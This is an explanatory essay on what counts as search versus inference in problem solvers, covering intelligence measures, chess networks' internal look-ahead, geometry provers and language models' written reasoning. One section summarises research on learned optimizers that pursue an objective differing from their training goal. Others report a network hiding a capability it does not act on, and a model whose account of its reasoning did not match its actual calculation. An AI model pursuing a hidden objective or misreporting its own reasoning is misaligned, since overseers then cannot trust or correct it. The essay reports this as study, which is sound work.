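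Dividing by time causes a different problem. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reopened the discussion, Richard Kennaway suggested measuring bits per second, but pointed out that the score would then rise in proportion to a computer's clock speed. This is a problem because running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

Dividing may be unnecessary. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one reader argued that Yudkowsky's measure already accounts for resources such as computing time and memory. This is true when slowness affects the outcome. A program that tests a million strings a second takes about half a second on average to solve our 20-bit puzzle, but more than six days to solve a 40-bit one. If it has only an hour for the 40-bit puzzle, it will usually fail and get no bits, while the eliminator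 will succeed because it needs at most 1,560 additions. Both programs solve the 20-bit puzzle within the hour, so the measure doesn't include the difference in effort.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, offer the most explicit measure of this kind. Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin want to compare the intelligence of very different living things, including ones without brains. They use Newell and Simon's idea of a problem space, with its states and the moves between them, and define search efficiency as:

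search efficiency = log10(expected cost of a random walk / expected cost for the agent)

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each extra point means it reaches its goal ten times more efficiently. Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to amoebas that follow a chemical signal and to flatworms that regrow their heads. Using assumptions meant to understate intelligence, they estimate that such organisms are between 200 and 10^21 times more efficient than blind search, which corresponds to scores of about 2.3 and 21.

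This definition counts anything that reaches its goal in few steps as an excellent searcher, and that includes the eliminator. But its score depends on what we count as a step.

| What counts as a step | Cost of blind search | Cost for the eliminator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing out a string | 524,288 | 1 | 5.7 |
| testing a string, or adding two clues | 524,288 | 380 | 3.1 |
| checking a string against one clue, or adding two clues | about 1,050,000 | 380 | 3.4 |
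| adding two clues | about 3 × 10^101 | 380 | about 99 |

The first three rows use the enumerator as the blind search. A true random walk that flips one randomly chosen bit at a time would take about 1.1 million flips, adding about 0.3 to the first two scores. The third row counts checks of single clues because the enumerator can drop a string as soon as the string breaks a clue, usually after about two checks. Checking a clue takes about as much work as adding two clues together, since both involve going through up to 20 bits. In the last row, the blind solver adds randomly chosen clues to each other until every clue involves only one bit.

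The formula gives 5.7 without the 380 additions and 3.1 with them. Someone who considers the additions inference, and only strings candidates, will leave them out, while someone who counts every operation as part of the search will include them. The formula was meant to measure search, but someone has to decide which steps count as search before it can give an answer.

Chis-Ciure and Levin require the random walk and the agent to work in the same problem space, with the same moves at the same costs. This excludes the second and third rows, where the two solvers make different moves. The first row meets the requirement only if the additions cost nothing. The last row meets it fully, but its score of 99 mostly reflects how badly a random walk does at elimination. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that unfairly handicapping the random walk leads to an overestimate of intelligence. They also say that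 living things often change their own problem spaces, for instance by relaxing a constraint. That makes it harder to decide which space the comparison should use.

François Chollet, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed another kind of efficiency in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge and how much experience it needed. A program can get very good at one task if programmers build the skill in or give it unlimited practice, but Chollet doesn't count that as intelligence.

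None of our four solvers acquires any skill by solving the puzzle, so Chollet's definition applies better to whoever invented their methods. Two students might each learn elimination from the same ten solved puzzles. The first tries procedures in her head until she finds one that gives the right answers. The second notices that when she adds two clues, the bits they share cancel out. If the students started with the same knowledge, they were equally efficient in Chollet's sense, because they needed the same experience to gain the same skill. The first student did much more trial and error, but this doesn't affect Chollet's measure, which counts practice and built-in knowledge rather than steps of thought.

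### What happens inside

Allen Newell argued in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* that a system is intelligent to the degree that it uses all the knowledge it has to pursue its goals. By this definition, a system that knows very little can still be fully intelligent if it uses everything it knows.

Newell's definition counts against the guesser, who had the clues and ignored them. With 20 bits, the enumerator and the eliminator both reach the answer the clues imply. With 200 bits, the eliminator needs at most 39,800 additions, while the enumerator would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, even though its clues determine the answer. So the definition favours elimination over testing only when testing takes too long.

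The answer table also uses all its knowledge, so it is perfectly intelligent by Newell's definition. That is odd, but Newell deliberately separated intelligence from knowledge, and the table has an enormous amount of knowledge. He also described a trade-off between preparation and deliberation, in which a chess program can reach the same strength by storing more knowledge beforehand or by working out more during the game.

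The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that good results are not enough for intelligence. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block holds that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the replies did all the thinking.

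One objection is that no such machine could exist because, like our answer table, it would be larger than the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because a definition of intelligence should also be correct for imaginary cases. A stronger objection is that our intuitions about a machine that large may be unreliable.

If Block is right, his argument distinguishes the table from both the enumerator and the eliminator, because those two work out an answer from the clues in front of them. It doesn't show that inference is more intelligent than search. Ranking the eliminator above the enumerator by their inner workings would require a separate argument that testing many candidates is a less intelligent way to work something out.

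### Banning the word

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the philosopher William James describes a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it and behind it, he doesn't, because the squirrel always faces him. The dispute ends once people separate the two meanings.

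In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for such cases. Two people who disagree stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state something they disagree about. If they can't, their dispute was verbal, unless the language has no other words for the subject. This exception is unlikely to matter here, because English has plenty of words for what solvers do.

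The test requires banning both "search" and "inference", since otherwise the argument could continue under the second word. With both words banned, no disagreement about the eliminator remains, because both sides agree that it adds clues at most 380 times, writes down one string, and never has to withdraw anything. There is also no disagreement left about the algebra that Newell and Simon described as a search without branches, or about the sudoku method that Simonis counted as solving without search.

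The two sides can still disagree about other questions without using either word:

- How many moves or explanations do people generate and reject without being aware of it? Ullman and Schulz left this open.
- When someone finds a better way to state a problem, such as counting the colours on the damaged checkerboard, has she usually tried several others first?
- Did people's problem-solving shortcuts originally come from trying things without knowing which would work, as Campbell believed?
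- How often can a solver reach the answer to a practical problem without supposing anything that it may have to withdraw?

Answering these questions would not always settle the argument about the word. According to Chalmers, one disagreement is part of another if settling it either way would also settle the other. If both sides learned that people generate and reject thousands of moves without noticing, they would agree that people search. If they learned that people don't do this, those who use the narrow definition would conclude that people don't search, but those who use the wide one could still say that they do. So the argument about people is partly about how they think and partly about what counts as search.

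Chalmers doubts that anything important is left to settle if people agree on what a solver does but still ask which of the two is *really* search. The remaining question is how a community uses a word, which people can investigate by studying that community.

*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* cautions that philosophers usually choose their words with care, so anyone who calls one of their disputes merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. Cohnitz (2020) argues in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if such a diagnosis is correct, the right response is to declare the dispute over. We can meet the burden of proof for the eliminator by listing every step, but not for a chess player, because nobody has a complete list of what she considered.

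The test also works on "intelligence". Suppose one person says that the enumerator and the eliminator are equally intelligent because both always succeed, and another says that the eliminator is more intelligent because it takes fewer steps. Without the word, the first person is talking about success and the second about the number of steps, so both can be right.

### What a definition is for

Chalmers doesn't conclude that all definitions are equally good. He recommends asking what role we want a word to play and then looking for something that can play it. He also points out that applying a word can have practical consequences. Whether an act legally counts as murder seriously affects people's lives, even if the dispute is partly about what "murder" means.

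A definition based on results is useful to someone who wants to know what a system will achieve, such as a possible buyer or a worried competitor. She may not care whether it tests strings or adds clues. But if she has seen it solve only 20-bit puzzles, she needs to know how it works to predict whether it can also solve 40-bit ones. A biologist who compares amoebas with flatworms may instead want a measure that corrects for how hard each one's problem is. Someone who wants to know whether a program or its programmers deserve the credit needs to look at how much of the work was done in advance.

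Some definitions are bad for almost any purpose. Legg and Hutter object to defining intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, because then one has to define abstract thinking. Defining intelligence as having knowledge raises the question of whether a library is intelligent. They also warn against defining something by a practical test for it. If "random" meant passing a certain list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Similarly, a list of answers would count as intelligent if intelligence meant passing a certain exam.

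A definition can also settle a dispute by accident. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense search space. The eliminator qualifies because a million strings may look immense to an observer, even though it never goes through them. "Search space" here describes how the problem looks to the observer, so the phrase is not evidence about what the eliminator does.

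The two definitions of "search" have different uses. The wide one suits johnswentworth, who cares whether a solver is retargetable. The enumerator and the eliminator can both take a new set of clues, so he has no reason to separate them. Vendrov's definition, which counts candidates, is more useful for predicting how much a solver will gain from a faster computer. On a computer twice as fast, the enumerator can handle one more bit in the same time, since each extra bit doubles the number of strings. The eliminator can handle about five more, since its work grows roughly with the cube of the number of bits. Calling both of them search does harm only if someone wrongly concludes that the eliminator would benefit from a quicker way to test strings.

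## Search and inference in trained AI systems

Vendrov and johnswentworth were also arguing about the prediction that training could produce an AI system containing a search nobody designed. The system would be a *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a person, changes these numbers little by little until the network's outputs score well.

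In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible values of the network's parameters. The danger is that training may produce a network that is also an optimizer but has a different objective.

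Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door is red. A network that plans routes to red objects will get the full reward. In a maze with blue doors, it may plan just as skilfully but head for a red object instead of a door.

Good results alone don't make something an optimizer by this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues think image-classifying networks are generally like the bottle cap. They say in a footnote that they assume search gives a system a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

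### The image classifier

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, found this definition hard to apply. An image classifier can start from a huge range of pictures, full of irrelevant detail, and narrow them through successive layers of calculation to a set of probabilities concentrated on one label, such as "cat". This is certainly narrowing, but it doesn't seem to be the worrying kind of optimization.

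Counting candidates doesn't help much in deciding whether a trained network searches. A classifier with 1,000 labels gives each of them a score, which could count as evaluating 1,000 candidates or as evaluating none, because the scores are its output. Requiring an internal objective favours the second answer, but then researchers have to recognise an objective inside a trained network, and NicholasKees and janus didn't know what one would look like.

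They add that people often search through constraints instead of solutions. A chess player may look for threats, since any successful plan has to deal with them. Researchers who look inside a network for candidate moves could therefore miss a search through threats, or find something that resembles candidate moves but plays no part in the network's decision.

### Chess at a glance

Chess is useful for gathering evidence because researchers can run the same network with and without a search program around it. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network that rates every legal move in a single pass. It reached an Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, of 2374 in a tournament of programs that play without tree search. When they used the network to evaluate the position after each legal move and played the move that led to the best position, the rating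 was 2466.

An earlier paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough idea of how much search this replaces. It reports tests of the networks from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess system, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same ideas. In the last column, a search program extended lines of play 400 times before each move and used the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

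| Network | Rates moves at a glance | Judges each next position | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Monroe and colleagues tied their ratings to the same scale, so their network seems to be about as strong without tree search as AlphaZero was with 400 simulations. But search added 440 points to the better of Leela's results without it, and a player with that advantage should score about 93%. The strongest programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela program, on a different scale from the ratings above.

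People call these networks "searchless", a word with the same ambiguity as "search". Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network that scores each legal move separately, so that a program can play the highest-scoring one. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so on the narrow definition the program searches about thirty candidates, one move deep.

Much of the networks' knowledge also comes from searches by other programs. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, which would have taken one copy of the program 8,864 days to produce. Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which an older network had searched 600 positions per move, and it learned to predict which moves that search would favour.

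Some researchers describe this standard of play as "grandmaster level". Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this label goes beyond the evidence. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where people have time to think. The only other games against a person that Miłosz and colleagues found were five against a player rated about 2100. The network won all five, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

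The networks may also depend on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' network fell towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The network's skill, like the chess masters' memory for positions, seems to rely heavily on recognition.

### Looking ahead inside a network

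A network could also look ahead internally, without a search program. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out what a Leela network would play if its calculation stopped after each of its fifteen layers. Its rating was about 1,000 after six layers, only slightly higher after eleven, and 2,268 after the last.

The network's ranking of moves changed a great deal from layer to layer, but the probabilities stayed about equally spread out, so it did not gradually narrow its choice. In one puzzle, it ranked captures highest in the early layers, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the knight sacrifice that forces mate. This looks more like revising a choice than eliminating alternatives, though it shows only which moves the network ranked highest at each stage, not how it calculated them.

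Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which the network favoured the winning move in an intermediate layer and then played something else. In 87% of them, the winning move was part of a line with a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced it with a quiet move. When they adjusted the network's calculation to reduce its preference for safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

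They checked whether the network had looked ahead in these puzzles using methods from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues' *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered version into the calculation for the original.

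If the network looks ahead to the rook move, changing its internal numbers for h4 should make it less likely to choose the knight move. On average, changing the numbers for the square of the player's second move had an effect large enough to reduce a 50% chance of the right first move to 13%. Changing the numbers for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, would have reduced it only to about 37%. A simple program could also read the second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

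Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found very weak signs that a chess network looks ahead as far as the player's fourth move. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two good lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both.

These experiments show that the network uses information about later moves, but not how it gets that information. It may work out that the rook can give mate after the sacrifice, or it may have learned the sacrifice and the mate as a single pattern. Even if it works out what follows, doing so for one line is closer to inference than to search. Cruz's result is better evidence of search, but it involves only two lines, far fewer than a chess engine examines. NicholasKees and janus also point out that networks of this type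 have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps they can take.

The evidence comes from puzzles chosen because looking ahead was likely to help, so it may not apply to ordinary play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network on puzzles alone, it improved more at puzzles than any other version they tried, but its chess rating fell by about 260 points.

Sandmann and colleagues report that a network can find a winning move internally and still not play it, so its behaviour may not reveal everything it can do. For people who worry about hidden search, this result matters more than what the process is called.

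### Adding points to a diagram

Programs that prove geometry theorems separate deduction from trial and error more clearly. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One way is to add a point D halfway between B and C. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match. D is an *auxiliary construction*, something the proof uses but the problem doesn't mention.

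In late 2025, Duan and colleagues described a program that uses no neural network and solved 28 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The program deduces what it can about the points in the diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, it adds points according to hand-written rules and tries again. Duan and colleagues also found that adding points at random was enough to match a silver medallist.

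Earlier results on the same thirty problems show how well deduction works by itself. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a trained network proposes the constructions. That year, Sinha and colleagues combined deduction with Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into algebraic equations.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction alone | 14 |
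| Deduction with Wu's method | 21 |
| Deduction with a network's constructions (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |
| Deduction with constructions from hand-written rules | 28 |

The programs used somewhat different deduction rules, so the differences aren't due only to the constructions. Still, deduction alone solved almost half the problems, which is good evidence that inference can accomplish a lot. Wu's method added seven more without proposing any new points, much as writing the damaged checkerboard as equations made that puzzle easy.

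Most of the remaining problems needed constructions, and finding those took trial and error. AlphaGeometry normally kept up to 512 partial attempts at each stage. It still solved 21 problems when it kept only eight, so the network was good at proposing points, but solving the last four took a much wider search.

A program can deduce everything its rules allow about a fixed set of points. But it could add endlessly many others, so it has to choose which to add, as a mathematician does when looking for a proof.

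### Who lives in which house?

Logic puzzles are a similar test for *language models*, networks trained to produce text. In ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles published by Lin and colleagues in 2025, the solver must work out details such as who lives in which house, what they drink and which pet they own. A puzzle with three houses and three attributes has 6^3 = 216 possible arrangements, and one with five houses and five attributes has 120^5, or about 25 billion.

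OpenAI's o1 model solved about 97% of puzzles with fewer than a thousand possible arrangements, but only a little over 40% of those with more than ten billion. Lin and colleagues also ran a conventional solver on each puzzle and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. Models did worse on puzzles where the solver reached more contradictions. Newer models are much stronger, so the pattern matters more now than the percentages.

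o1's drop in accuracy on larger puzzles could mean that it was searching through arrangements and ran out of time when there were too many, but careless inference could produce the same drop. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a three-step deduction correctly 97% of the time, but an 85-step one only 43%. Larger puzzles usually take more steps and lead to more contradictions, so accuracy alone can't show which explanation is correct. A better test would compare puzzles of the same size that differ only in whether propagation can solve them.

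### Reading a model's reasoning

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out their working before they answer, which seems to show directly how they reach their answers. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this working to study how models play four-in-a-row, a game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study planning in people.

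Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models and collected 9,696 pieces of reasoning from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They had another language model, GPT-5, list the moves and replies discussed in each piece, and compared samples of its lists with lists made by people. The models' longest lines averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, while estimates for people are between four and six. The estimates for people are indirect, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

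Models that discussed more first moves won more often, but once this was taken into account, looking further ahead made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from the positions discussed. For every model they analysed, a formula that used only the position straight after each first move predicted better than one that also used the deeper lines. Only the first formula was correct in 1,236 cases, and only the second in 512.

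They also tested whether the written reasoning affected the choice. They deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again using what was left.

| What was left out, besides the final decision | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| everything about the chosen move | 32% to 60% |
| everything about the most-discussed alternative | 0% to 1.2% |
| only the deeper lines after the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

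So the text does affect the choice, but the deeper lines in it hardly matter. This is search in the narrow sense, since the models compare several moves, but it is shallower than the text suggests. The test may miss some deeper search, because a paragraph about the first move might contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead, and that verdict would remain after the deeper lines were deleted. However, the prediction formulas provide separate evidence that the search is shallow.

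Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deeper lines may even be sensible if a model often gets future positions wrong. They studied only one game, so models may use their reasoning differently elsewhere.

Other work also casts doubt on how systematic models' written reasoning is and how well it describes the process. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli argued in 2025 that reasoning models wander through possible solutions, sometimes returning to the same ones. In the same year, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the total while another found its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

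An argument about whether a model searches is weaker if it rests only on what the model writes, because the model could list ten candidates after it had already chosen one, or write a single deduction after comparing many candidates internally.

### Did added search fall short?

*Reasoning is not search*, written by a chess player, responded to a popular expectation that search would help language models reach superhuman strength, as it had helped networks do at chess and Go. There were rumours that OpenAI was working on this, and several papers tried adding Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, to language models. The author thought this kind of search might often be enough, but suspected it would not be for open-ended problems.

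In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search without success for its reasoning model R1, an early result that supported the author's doubts about the method. There are vastly more ways to continue a piece of text than there are legal moves in a chess position, and it is hard to train a network to judge an unfinished argument. DeepSeek instead rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. The model learned to write long reasoning in which it sometimes goes back and tries another approach, so it still uses trial and error, though without a search program.

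Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is evidence on the other side. Its language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the resulting programs, and the system builds on the best ones. This is plainly search in the narrow sense. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than required by the method people had used for decades.

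Whether this refutes the author depends on what "open-ended" means. Nobody had known that 48 multiplications were enough, so the problem was open in the ordinary sense. But a program could check every proposal and count the multiplications. The author's examples of constraints included the tournament standings and the air in the room, which nobody had listed in advance. AlphaEvolve doesn't show that search can handle problems that lack even a test for proposed solutions.

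Many of the most impressive results don't help answer this question, because the companies haven't published their methods in enough detail. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind said that its model explored several possible solutions in parallel, but neither company gave enough information for outsiders to count the attempts. The same is true of later successes, up to October 2026, wherever the method remains secret. Even with a simple board game, Chen and colleagues had to leave the commercial models out of their analysis because the companies provide only summaries of the models' reasoning.
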